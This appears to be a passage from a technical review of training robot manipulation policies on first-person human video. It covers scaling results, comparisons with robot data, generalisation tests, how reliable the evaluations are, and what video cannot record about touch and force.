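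Planning makes such errors more harmful because the computer picks the plan with the best predicted result. If 100 plans would each succeed half the time, and the model's estimates are off by about 10 percentage points in random directions, the best-looking plan will have an estimated success rate of around 75% but a real one of 50%. Considering more plans makes this worse, since the search has more chances to find one that the model overrates.

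Errors also grow when a model uses its own output as input. If the predicted position of a cup drifts by 2 mm with each generated frame, it is 6 cm off after 30 frames. DreamDojo can run for more than a minute at 10 frames a second without the picture breaking down, but objects can still be in the wrong place even when the picture is stable.

New camera frames let the robot correct many of these mistakes as it works. If the hand stops short of the cup, the next image shows the gap and the policy can try again. But this works only when the error is visible. A half-turned screw can look finished in both the predicted video and the real camera image, so neither shows that the robot needs to keep turning.

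## How much performance rises with more video and compute

A developer with 20,000 hours of human video could buy ten times as much for a few million dollars, and needs to know how much the extra video would improve performance. To find out, researchers train the same model on growing amounts of video and test every version in the same way. If the results follow a simple curve, they call it a *scaling law* and may use it to estimate the effect of still more data. In April 2026 NVIDIA claimed the "first-ever dexterity scaling law", and in August Dyna Robotics claimed the "first true scaling law in robotics".

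### EgoScale's straight line

Zheng and colleagues pretrained EgoScale on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They skipped mid-training and post-trained directly on the robot tasks, so that differences would come from the video. The average completion score rose at every step, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

They also measured validation loss on 2,000 human recordings. At 20 moments in each recording, the model generated 16 possible chunks of movement. The researchers averaged the 16 and calculated the squared difference from the person's labelled wrist and hand movement. The lowest loss that each version reached lay almost exactly on a line:

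L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but it is probably in thousands of hours. If D were in hours, the formula would give a loss of zero at about 2,980 hours, where ln(D) = 8, and a negative loss beyond that, which is impossible for a squared error. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even 0.0245 and 0.0025, the most favourable values that round to the printed ones, give a slightly negative loss at 20,000 hours.

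| Hours of video | Loss if D is in hours | Loss if D is in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0219 |
| 4,000 | −0.0009 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 | −0.0036 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 | −0.0057 | 0.0150 |

With D in thousands of hours, the loss fell by about 37% over the measured range. If extended, the line would reach zero at around 3 million hours. People do the same task in different ways, so no model can predict their movements perfectly, and the loss must start to fall more slowly before that point.

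The five measurements don't show where the fitted line stops holding. For example, the curve 0.024 × D^(−0.157), with D in thousands of hours, matches the line at 1,000 and 20,000 hours and stays within about 0.0005 of it in between. At a million hours, the curve gives a loss of 0.0081, while the line gives 0.0033. Zheng and colleagues write in their results that they do not extrapolate beyond the measured range, although their introduction says the law enables them to.

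The paper also reports "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling of the data but not per hour. On this line, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces the loss as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each hour in the later step has a tenth of the effect. The completion score rose by an average of 0.095 per doubling. At that rate it would reach its maximum of 1 at about 170,000 hours, so this trend has to flatten too.

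Zheng and colleagues say that the loss on human recordings strongly predicts how well the robot performs. But their evidence comes from only five models, and both loss and robot performance improve with more hours of video, so the two would correlate even if they had no other connection. A better test would compare models that trained on equal amounts of video but reached different losses.

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that EgoScale's results relied on a robot hand that moves much like a human one and on a small set of carefully matched human and robot recordings. The scaling test left out those recordings but still used the humanlike hand, so the curve could be flatter for a robot with simpler hands.

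### Human video and robot data at equal hours

EgoScale's curve doesn't show whether robot data would have helped more. Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of data by pretraining a WAM on 100 to 5,000 hours of either egocentric video or recordings from various robots. They post-trained every version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They then measured the error in predicting robot movements on new recordings of those tasks and on 25 tasks not in the post-training data.

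| Pretraining | Loss on the 15 tasks | Loss on the 25 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original video model | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

The first row is calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper. On the 15 tasks, human video and robot data were almost equally useful. On the unseen tasks, human video gave a 20% lower loss than robot data, and adding more robot data made no consistent difference. In both tests, the first 100 hours of human video reduced the loss by at least as much as the next 4,900 hours.

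The human video contained more examples per hour than the robot data. The 100-hour sets had about 45,000 human recordings, averaging 8 seconds each, and about 8,000 robot recordings, averaging 45 seconds. The robot recordings were longer partly because teleoperated robots move slowly and spend a lot of time idle.

If the number of recordings per hour stays the same in the larger sets, 5,000 hours of robot data hold about 400,000 recordings, as many as roughly 890 hours of human video. On the trend Ma and colleagues report, that much human video would give a loss of about 0.0217 on the unseen tasks, far below the robot data's 0.0254. On the 15 familiar tasks, the loss would be about 0.0073, slightly worse than with robot data. The number of recordings could therefore explain human video's small lead on familiar tasks but not its larger lead on unseen tasks.

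The larger lead more likely comes from variety. Ma and colleagues selected the human video for its range of objects, skills and places, while most robot data comes from a limited number of laboratories. They also made sure the robot data contained none of the test tasks. If the human video shows people doing some of those tasks, part of its advantage comes from that overlap. A developer would still benefit, since human video covers so many activities, but the result would be weaker evidence of generalisation.

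The abstract's figures of 24% lower loss and 52.5% and 90% higher success rates compare the egocentric model with one that had no such pretraining. The abstract's phrase "with the same amount of pretraining data" makes them read like a comparison with robot data, so the result sounds more favourable to human video than it was. Egocentric pretraining gave 20% lower loss than pretraining on robot data, and the real-robot trials didn't include a model pretrained on robot data.

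In those trials, an AgiBot robot placed a cup on a coaster, sorted fruit and vegetables, and used a stamp. The model pretrained on first-person human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the model without this pretraining. This comparison shows only that pretraining on human video is much better than no extra pretraining. Ma and colleagues call their results preliminary.

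### Which parts of a movement improve

A single loss figure can hide large differences between the arm and the fingers. In *EgoStudy* (November 2026), Yuan and colleagues measured the two separately. They trained a VLA and a WAM on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of their 1,850 hours of human video. Robot data made up a quarter of the training samples in every run, so only the human video changed.

More human video helped the models predict where the wrist should go. As the share of the video used for training rose from 1% to 100%, the error in wrist position on recordings from a real two-handed robot fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the WAM. On simulated household tasks, it fell by 14.6% and 9.6%, respectively. Errors for wrist rotation and the fingers did not fall consistently.

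Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on 24 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Model | Success with 1% of the video | Success with 100% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | 38.3% | 43.8% | 5.5 points |
| WAM | 39.6% | 45.4% | 5.8 points |

Each percentage comes from 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 additional successes. For the VLA, the standard error of the difference is

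√(0.383 × 0.617/240 + 0.438 × 0.562/240) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about −3 to +14 points, and the WAM's is nearly the same. Averaging the two gains narrows the interval to between −1 and +12 points. (The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller, because both versions attempted the same 24 tasks.) The extra video probably helped, but this test can't rule out that it made no difference, even though the amount of video grew a hundredfold.

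#### Why the finger results differ from EgoScale's

The finger result looks surprising next to EgoScale, which did much worse when Zheng and colleagues removed the finger labels. Several differences between the studies could explain it:

- **Amount of video.** Yuan and colleagues' full dataset of 1,850 hours is near the bottom of EgoScale's range. Finger errors may need much more video before they fall.
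- **Finger labels.** Yuan and colleagues predicted the positions and orientations of the fingertips. EgoScale predicted joint angles for the robot's own hand, which gave more consistent results than fingertips in Zheng and colleagues' tests.
- **Robot data.** Yuan and colleagues mixed robot recordings with accurate finger labels into pretraining, which left less for the noisier human labels to add.
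- **Test data.** EgoScale's loss combines wrist and hand errors on human recordings. Yuan and colleagues measured them separately on robot recordings.

The studies may not conflict. EgoScale showed that finger labels help and that the overall score rises with more video, but not that finger predictions improve. Better wrist movements could account for part of the rise. Separate finger errors for the 1,000-hour and 20,000-hour versions of EgoScale would show whether finger predictions also improve with more video.

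Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the human labels hide small finger movements more easily than large wrist movements. During contact, a slight error can also change which part of a finger touches the object. If they are right, better hand tracking may improve finger motion more than additional hours of video would.

#### How VLAs and WAMs respond

The WAM usually had lower error, but the VLA improved more as the amount of human video increased. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues compared each model's internal representations of human scenes with those of robot scenes. With more human video, the two became more similar in the VLA but not in the WAM.

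The paper's explanation is that a VLA outputs only movements, so it can learn to ignore whether the hand in the picture is human or robotic. A WAM must also predict the next frames, which depend on how the hand looks. This is plausible, but in the paper's test the two success rates rose by almost the same amount.

### More hours or more kinds of task

A company that wants to expand its dataset can film more of the same tasks or add new ones. *Ego4WAM* tests both, starting from 1,000 hours that cover the 500 most common tasks in its data. One series keeps those tasks and increases the hours. The other adds rarer tasks while keeping the average hours per task about the same. Success rates on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot policies, were:

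| Human video | Generalisation tests | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1,000 hours | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 500 tasks, 4,000 hours | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| 6,000 tasks, 12,000 hours | 7.0% | 16.2% |

The largest dataset had three times as many hours as the 4,000-hour one but did no better. Results on precision tests got worse as rarer tasks were added. *Ego4WAM* recommends covering common actions thoroughly before adding many rare ones. Differences of about a point mean little at such low success rates, but the results don't support the idea that every extra hour of video helps.

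The finding is compatible with Ma and colleagues' case for variety, because variety can mean new places and objects as well as new tasks. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues in which robots generalised better with more environments and objects, while further demonstrations soon stopped helping. For example, a robot may learn more about pouring from video of a hundred kitchens than from video of a hundred rare crafts.

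Yuan and colleagues' test of pretraining on more varied video appears to show a large benefit, but its design is unclear. They compared pretraining on EgoDex alone, about 630 hours of tabletop activity, with pretraining on a similar amount of video from several sources. The error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high with EgoDex alone. They write in one place that both versions also trained on robot data, but in another that the gap partly reflects a difference in robot data. If the EgoDex version had no robot data, that alone could explain most of the gap, since the test measured robot movements. Their caption test is easier to interpret because only the captions changed.

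#### Using the same video differently

*Ego4WAM* also compares ways of training on human video. The percentages are average success rates over all RoboDojo categories.

| Training before the robot demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| No human video | 3.15% |
| 12,000 hours with hand labels | 6.42% |
| 15,000 hours of video prediction, no hand labels | 9.45% |
| Video prediction, then training with hand labels | 10.78% |
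| Video prediction, with movements based partly on the predicted future | 14.35% |

The last version used the same 15,000 hours of video as the third, but the model also used its own prediction of the future when choosing a movement, which added 4.9 points. Video prediction helped most with precision, where success rose from 1.25% to 16.25%. Training with hand labels alone reached 3%. The two kinds of training used different amounts of computing power, which may explain part of the difference.

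The best *Ego4WAM* model still failed in about six of every seven attempts. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a higher average success rate, 22.48%, mainly because it did much better on tests of memory and open-ended instructions. But it succeeded in only 4% of the precision tests, compared with 22.25% for the best *Ego4WAM* model.

#### Replacing robot demonstrations

A trial with real robots suggests how many robot demonstrations human video can replace. The task was to fold a cloth, and the policy always had 500 human demonstrations of it. With 100 robot demonstrations as well, it succeeded in 80% of attempts under familiar conditions. With only 20, it failed to learn the task properly. After training on the 12,000 hours of varied human video, it reached 80% with the same 20 robot demonstrations.

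The varied video seemed to reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed by 80, but much of that gain may have come from robot data used in the same training stage. That stage included about 90 hours of robot data, some of which showed robots folding towels. The towels and scenes differed from those in the test, but the folding motion was probably similar.

### Hundreds of thousands of hours

NVIDIA tested human video at a much larger scale by comparing GR00T 2 trained without it and with all of it. According to 易, average progress on 72 tasks for the robot Dexter was 50% without the video and 70% with it. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* describes these figures as success rates. If they measure progress instead, the share of tasks completed could have risen by more or less than 20 points.

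The gain is notable because GR00T 2 also trained on almost 34,000 hours of recordings from teleoperated robots and handheld grippers. If NVIDIA trained both versions on those recordings, human video added a good deal even to an unusually large robot dataset. But comparing none of the 402,730 hours of human video with all of them doesn't show how performance changes with amounts in between. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the first 100 hours produced about half of the total improvement on unseen tasks, and a small part of the video may likewise have produced much of GR00T 2's gain.

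The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, reports on two other large tests. The Chinese retailer JD trained its JoyAI-RA 0.5 model on about 5,300 to 53,000 hours of human video, and its score on a real robot kept rising as the hours increased. Dyna Robotics trained versions of DYNA-2 on up to a million hours. Each larger DYNA-2 dataset contained all the smaller ones and kept the same proportions from each source.

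gmagazine, which reposted a summary of Dyna's report, gives these results:

| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings, before any robot training | Average robot score after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% |

The robot score is an average over 14 tasks, each with at most ten hours of robot data. It rose at every step, which is the best available evidence that human video keeps helping well beyond EgoScale's 20,000 hours.

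However, most of the gain in the last step comes from a single task. No version trained on 100,000 hours or less ever turned the key of a lockbox, while the million-hour version did so 90% of the time. If all tasks count equally towards the average, that result accounts for 6.4 of the 8 points. The average for the other 13 tasks rose only from about 48% to 50%, despite ten times as much video. A developer couldn't have predicted the lockbox result from the average, or known in advance which task the extra video would help.

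Dyna fitted power laws to both kinds of error. The error on human recordings is proportional to D^(−0.0184), and the error on robot recordings is proportional to D^(−0.0713). If these trends continue, reaching Dyna's goal of ten million hours would lower the first by about 4% and the second by about 15%.

Another Dyna experiment casts doubt on human validation loss as a guide to robot performance. The company held the amount of video with action labels at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours without them. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose by about 4%. Zheng and colleagues' result suggests that developers could look only at the human recordings, but here they would have concluded that the extra video did not help.

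Outsiders can't yet check most of this. topicqueue notes that Dyna designed, ran and scored its own tests and has released no weights, code or data. JD hasn't released weights either. Other groups could repeat part of Dyna's test of error on robot recordings with their own models, because 27 of the 39 tasks come from a public dataset.

The rates of improvement also vary widely between studies:

| Study or model | What the error measures | Range in hours | Average fall per tenfold increase |
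|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Wrist and hand, human recordings | 1,000–20,000 | 30% |
| Ma and colleagues | Robot movements, unseen tasks | 100–5,000 | 8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, VLA | Wrist position, real robot | 18–1,850 | 11% |
| DYNA-2 | Human recordings | 1,000–1,000,000 | 4% |
| DYNA-2 | Robot recordings | 1,000–1,000,000 | 15% |

The studies use different models, labels and error measures, so the table can't show which data is best. One group's scaling law is also an unreliable way to forecast another group's results. For example, EgoScale and DYNA-2 both measure errors on human recordings, but EgoScale's errors fall several times faster.

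### Compute

The effect of more computing power is harder to assess, because these studies mostly vary the amount of video. The easiest measure to compare is the number of examples a model processes in training (steps times examples per step). *PointWAM* (2026) reports pretraining NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on EgoDex with a much smaller compute budget.

| Training run | Steps × examples per step | Examples processed |
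|---|---|---|
| EgoScale, human pretraining | 100,000 × 8,192 | 819 million |
| EgoScale, mid-training | 50,000 × 2,048 | 102 million |
| EgoScale, post-training | 10,000 × 512 | 5.1 million |
| GR00T N1.6 on EgoDex, in *PointWAM* | 30,000 × 192 | 5.8 million |

The pretraining in *EgoScale* processed about 140 times as many examples as the run in *PointWAM*. The ratio of total computation could be larger or smaller, because the computation per example depends on the size of the model, the number of images and whether the model also predicts video. *EgoScale* reports using 256 GB200 chips, but its description of the training doesn't give the duration. A week would come to about 43,000 chip-hours and a 30-day month to about 184,000.

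The number of examples processed also helps explain EgoScale's curve. If every version trained for the same number of steps, the 1,000-hour version processed each frame almost eight times on average. EgoScale reports that the loss of the versions trained on the least video fell at first and then levelled off or rose, which is typical of a model starting to memorise its training data. More compute wouldn't have helped those versions much. The 20,000-hour version processed only about one example for every three frames and was still improving, so longer training might have lowered its loss without any new video.

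Extra compute can also go into larger models. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the VLA's 4-billion-parameter backbone with an 8-billion-parameter one, extra human video helped about as much. The WAM benefited from extra video with a 14-billion-parameter video model but much less with a 5-billion-parameter one. This suggests that WAMs need a large model to benefit from egocentric video, but the two video models also differ in design, and the smaller one compresses images more heavily. Zheng and colleagues expect further gains from enlarging the model and the dataset together, but their scaling test varied only the data.

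Ma and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues kept the training budget equal in their main comparisons, so longer training doesn't explain their gains. Longer training is harder to rule out for the largest models. Infobae reports GR00T 2's running speed and the time it takes to adapt to a new task, and gmagazine gives similar details for DYNA-2, but neither reports how many chips or training steps the pretraining used. If the million-hour version of DYNA-2 also trained for longer than the smaller versions, some of its improvement came from the extra training rather than the extra video.

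## When skills carry over to new objects, tasks and robot bodies

Papers on egocentric video often claim that their policies "generalise", which can mean at least five different abilities. Suppose a robot has learned to put three particular mugs on a shelf in one kitchen.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | A mug with a shape it has never handled |
| Scene | The same mugs in a different kitchen |
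| Task | Hanging a mug on a hook |
| Combination of known steps | Opening a cupboard and putting a mug inside, after learning each step separately |
| Robot body | Putting the mugs on the shelf with a different arm or hand |

A robot's skills may carry over to new objects, tasks or robot bodies, but not necessarily to all three. For example, a new mug may need only a slightly different grip, whereas hanging one on a hook needs a movement the robot has never practised.

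To interpret a test on something new, readers also need to know which training data lacked it. Researchers often call an object or room unseen when it is missing from the robot data, even if the human video shows people using that object in that room. EgoScale's one-shot policy had 100 human demonstrations of folding the shirt, and its G1 test followed mid-training that included G1 recordings. Evidence on new tasks can also be indirect. Ma and colleagues measured only prediction error on their 25 unseen tasks, and their robot trials tested new objects.

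### What robots learned only from people

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot can learn something that appears only in human video. They used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, the company where most of them work. Half of the fine-tuning data showed people and included something that the robot data lacked. The other half showed a robot doing the most similar task they had recordings of. The model learned from both in the same way, except that the human video had no labels for opening and closing a gripper.

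| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting bottles on a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures are success rates. The table-clearing score gives a point for each correctly placed item, and the egg figure is sorting accuracy.

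Each score comes from 20 to 40 trials, which is enough to show a real gain on the spice rack. For the dresser, the 95% interval for the gain would be about −4 to +54 points with 20 trials per policy, and about +5 to +45 with 40.

Random sorting would put about half the eggs in the right carton, so 57% is close to guessing. At 78%, the robot had clearly learned something about the rule, but if it placed all 12 eggs and its mistakes were independent, it would sort every egg correctly only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

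The egg task also comes closest of these to testing whether the robot can combine known steps, because it could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton. But the human video showed the whole sorting task, so the robot didn't have to combine the steps without an example.

For the two tidying tasks, people filmed themselves for about three hours per task in the same kitchen and bedroom where the robot later worked. A customer might have to do the same at home. Filming would probably be easier than teleoperating a robot there, but a robot that needed this footage could not start work in a new kitchen right away.

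#### The role of earlier robot data

The benefit of the human video depended on how varied the model's robot pretraining data was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the test with models pretrained on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the scene and task combinations in their data for the target robots. A final model added data from other kinds of robot.

With 0% or 25% of the combinations, human video didn't improve the models. On the dresser task, it didn't help at 50% either, and may have made the policy worse. With 75% or more, the gains from human video were substantial, and adding data from other robots increased them. More robot pretraining alone didn't teach the model to sort eggs, since no robot had done it, but it helped the model learn to sort from human video.

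This makes human video look more like a supplement to varied robot data than a replacement for it. A small laboratory that copied the method without a large robot dataset might get no benefit. The larger shares presumably also contained more hours, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

On the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as useful as recordings of the target robot doing the same task. On the table-clearing task, Kareer and colleagues report 65% with target-robot data and 25% with human video. They don't explain why the 25% is so far below the 63% in their main test. Demonstrations from a different robot arm also helped with clearing the table, though less than data from the target robot. This fits their view that a human can be treated as one more embodiment in the training data.

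### What overlapping features show

Kareer and colleagues think that varied pretraining leads a model to represent people and robots in similar ways. To check this, they fed human and robot recordings into the fine-tuned models and averaged the first 200 output vectors for each observation. They plotted these averages in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar ones close together. With little pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. With more varied pretraining, the groups increasingly overlapped.

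All the models had the same fine-tuning data, so the difference must come from pretraining. The models with more overlap also learned more from human video, but varied pretraining could cause both effects without the overlap being useful. t-SNE also distorts distances, so the map shows a trend but can't measure how similar the features are. The groups could also overlap because a model represents different tasks similarly, such as a person sorting eggs and a robot clearing a table, which wouldn't help the robot sort eggs.

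*AtomEgo* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that pulled the features of matching human and robot recordings together. With the penalty, a real robot succeeded in 49 of 140 attempts, down from 61 without it. The drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that pulling features together helps.

They also compared the features of three of their finished models. The model whose features were most similar for a person and a robot doing the same task also had the most similar features for different tasks. It performed worse on the robot than a model whose features differed more between tasks. Similar features for humans and robots probably help only if the model can still tell one task from another.

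### When human video helps, does nothing or does harm

The people in Kareer and colleagues' videos were demonstrating tasks for a robot. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead used 532 cooking videos in which people moved naturally. Several outside cameras had also filmed each scene, so the researchers could calculate hand positions much more accurately than from the head camera alone. This gave them 28 hours of usable hand motion.

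The study combined the video with robot demonstrations of six tasks, such as picking up a spatula, pulling a mug into a marked square and putting a book on a shelf. An "environment" here means a particular object or set of objects on a particular tablecloth, and each one has 50 demonstrations. The tests used new objects of the same kinds on new tablecloths.

| Robot training environments per task | Robot data only | With human video |
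|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

Training in five environments with human cooking videos worked as well as training in ten without them, so the videos replaced about 250 robot demonstrations per task. With ten environments, adding the videos raised the success rate for pulling the mug from 38.3% to 71.7%, but the rate fell from 61.7% to 55.0% for stacking bowls and from 71.7% to 68.3% for turning a mug upright. Both drops are small enough to be chance.

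The videos seem to have taught movement as well as what objects look like. On five of the six tasks, every failure the group examined in policies trained without human video was a miss by a few centimetres. Human video raised success from 29.2% to 82.8% in the same comparison. The group had chosen environments where the video clearly helped, which exaggerates the gap, but the policies must have become better at the last few centimetres of a movement. The evidence for pouring was inconclusive.

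#### What reduced the benefit

Changes to the method removed much of the gain. These are averages over the six tasks with three robot environments:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.5% |
| Hand positions estimated from the head camera | 24.7% |
| 145 hours of EgoDex instead of the cooking videos | 19.4% |
| Human and robot movements share input and output layers | 17.5% |
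| Each image compressed to a single vector | 14.7% |
| No human video | 12.0% |

The head-camera software placed the hand's joints an average of 18.6 cm from their true positions. After the group corrected for the hand's overall position, direction and size, the error fell to 1.6 cm. The software therefore got the hand's shape roughly right but often put the hand in the wrong place, because a single camera has trouble judging distance.

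Mismatched cameras could remove the benefit of human video. An object of width X at distance Z appears fX/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With the group's settings, a mug 8 cm wide and 50 cm away fills about 15% of the image's width in the matched version and 5% in the badly mismatched one. In the spatula test, the policy succeeded in 40.0% of attempts with a moderate mismatch and 25.0% with a bad one, compared with 26.2% without human video.

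The result for shared layers appears to contradict that of Kareer and colleagues, who treated human and robot data the same way. But their method worked only after pretraining on varied robot data, and the policy of Li, Prakash and colleagues had no such pretraining. A developer with few robot recordings may get better results by giving human and robot movements separate layers.

#### A larger test with mixed results

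Wu and colleagues combined about 1,560 hours of robot data with 1,080 hours of EgoVerse. They also recorded about 20 hours of people and robots doing the same tasks. After pretraining, every model received the same robot demonstrations of seven tasks. The robot then attempted each task ten times under familiar conditions and ten times after a change, such as a rotated pot, a heavier cup or dimmer light.

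| Pretraining | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VLA, robot data only | 30 of 70 | 16 of 70 |
| VLA, human and robot data mixed, separate output layers | 32 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| VLA, human video, then matched recordings, then robot data | 45 of 70 | 30 of 70 |
| WAM, robot data only | 21 of 70 | 19 of 70 |
| WAM, human and robot data mixed | 15 of 70 | 14 of 70 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that human video is especially useful when conditions change. The VLA's totals support this, but its results varied widely by task. Under changed conditions, all 29 of the mixed VLA's successes came from three tasks, and it failed every attempt at the other four. With the version trained in three stages, successes on familiar cup-hanging rose from one in ten attempts to all ten, but successes on a task with bread and a pot fell from ten to two.

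When a policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a task, ten attempts reveal little more than two or three would. The 70 attempts are then closer to seven observations, and a policy from another training run might succeed at different tasks. The three-stage VLA may also have had more training. Wu and colleagues say that all pretraining runs had the same number of steps, but they list 97,728 steps for the VLA's final stage alone, as many as for an entire run on robot data.

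The WAM's decline is also uncertain. Its total fell by 11 successes, and button pressing accounts for eight of those. Wu and colleagues suggest that it learned to predict how scenes change without connecting those changes to robot movements. That may be true of this mixture, but the WAMs in *Ego4WAM* and in the study by Yuan and colleagues did better with human video.

DexWild, a 2025 system cited in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), succeeded in 68.5% of attempts in new environments, nearly four times the rate with robot data alone. But its performance fell when the share of human video in its training data became too high.

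### Claims of learning without robot demonstrations

*HumanEgo* trains a separate policy for each task on 30 minutes of video from Aria glasses. Software erases the person's arm from the image and draws a virtual gripper in its place. It also calculates where each object is relative to each hand. These relative positions mean much the same for a hand and a gripper.

The policies averaged 92.5% over four tasks, with 40 trials each:

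- putting a croissant on a plate
- restacking cups
- watering flowers with two arms
- turning a crank

A standard policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation averaged 51.2%. For a fairer comparison, *HumanEgo* also trained its own design on teleoperation, which scored 65% on the croissant task, compared with 95% from human video. A human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so part of human video's advantage comes from having about 45 demonstrations instead of 30.

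Most of the benefit came from the relative positions. In the flower task, a policy with only the raw human images succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. Using images of the robot itself, which removed the difference in appearance, raised success to only 32.5%. Adding the relative positions to the raw human images raised it to 85%.

The same trained policies also ran on Franka and UR10 arms with a different camera, which is a real test of new robot bodies. However, a jointed hand would be a much harder test, because all of these arms had two-finger grippers, and the policy only has to specify where the gripper goes and whether it closes.

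*HumanEgo* needs no robot demonstrations, but its developers had to supply:

- the Aria glasses' hand tracking, since success dropped sharply with single-camera software
- the position of the robot's camera relative to each arm
- a depth camera
- a text prompt for each object

The method also assumes that an object doesn't slip or turn in the grip, and its precision levels off at about 1 cm. These limits would rule out most of Zhang Li's work at the sewing machine.

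#### Replacing the person with a robot

*EgoEngine* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) converts first-person human video into training data for a robot hand with 12 degrees of freedom. It removes the person from the video, draws the robot in the same scene and calculates matching robot movements. A policy then trains on the converted clips as if they were robot demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tested this on a real robot with four tasks, including opening a drawer and hitting a nail with a hammer. They describe it as the first time a policy for a jointed hand has learned from first-person video without real robot demonstrations.

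In simulation, the retargeted hand movements alone succeeded on only 17% of the selected clips from TACO, a public dataset, and 10% of the group's own clips. *EgoEngine* therefore adjusts the movements in a simulator until the object follows roughly the same path as in the video. For difficult passages, it trains a small correction policy by trial and error. Success on the TACO clips rose to 83%.

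The conversion requires a 3D model of each object and a person to mark the object in the first frame. The group also selected 16 demonstration pairs from a dataset of 2,500 video sequences to suit its robot and software, so the 83% may be much higher than the rate for clips chosen at random. *Ego2X* (2026) describes a similar conversion for both grippers and jointed hands, but its developers have not yet finished testing it on a physical robot.

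These methods replace teleoperation with measuring the set-up and modelling the objects. That could be worthwhile in a workshop with a few known parts. In an ordinary home, where people keep moving things and buying new ones, the preparation could take longer than recording a few robot demonstrations.

### How reliable the robot tests are

All of these groups tested their own policies, mostly on tasks that they had chosen themselves.

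| Study | Attempts per policy and task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 20–40 | Whole task for two tasks, partial credit for two |
| Li, Prakash and colleagues | 60 | Whole task |
| Wu and colleagues | 20, half of them under changed conditions | Whole task |
| *HumanEgo* | 40 | Success rate |

If a policy's true success rate is 50%, its score will usually fall between 28% and 72% over 20 attempts, and between 37% and 63% over 60. Measuring the difference between two such policies to within 5 points would take about 770 attempts with each. The large gains in these studies can't all be due to chance, but a gain of a few points on one task is almost no evidence that a policy has improved.

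Li, Prakash and colleagues ran 3,480 attempts, far more than Wu and colleagues. But they report the best saved version of each model. If they used the test results to choose that version, the scores are too high. Suppose five equally good versions each have a true success rate of 50%. After 60 attempts with each, the best would score about 57% on average through luck alone. This would raise scores similarly for models trained with and without human video, so the gain from human video is more trustworthy than the success rates.

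Comparisons with other methods are harder to judge. *HumanEgo* rebuilt five competing methods, which averaged between 1.9% and 45.0%, and gave them the same training video, hand tracking and robot controller. This is fairer than copying numbers from other papers, but a team usually knows best how to tune its own method, so the original developers might have got better results.

The choice of tasks can affect the result more than the number of attempts. *EgoEngine*'s simulation test used clips that suited its software, and NVIDIA picked GR00T 2's 50 tasks from those the model had already learned well. Wu and colleagues fixed the starting positions, time limits and success criteria before their tests, so nobody could change the rules after a bad result. But an operator who knows which policy is running can still place a cup slightly more favourably. An outside group could avoid both problems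 by choosing the tasks itself and not telling the person who sets up the table which policy is running.

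## What video does not record: touch, force and the effects of one's own actions

A cook wearing a head camera takes an egg from its box and carries it to the stove. The video shows where her hand went and how her fingers closed, but not how hard they pressed. She would have dropped the egg if she had pressed too lightly, or cracked it if she had pressed too hard.

| | What the cook feels | What the video contains |
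|---|---|---|
| Grip force | Pressure on the fingertips, tension in the muscles | At most a slight flattening of the fingertips |
| Slip | Tiny vibrations in the skin | Nothing until the egg visibly moves |
| Weight | Tension in the muscles and tendons | The egg's size and how fast it rises |
| Stiffness | How much the shell gives when pressed | No visible change unless it breaks |
| Friction | Whether the shell is slippery | Perhaps a wet shine |

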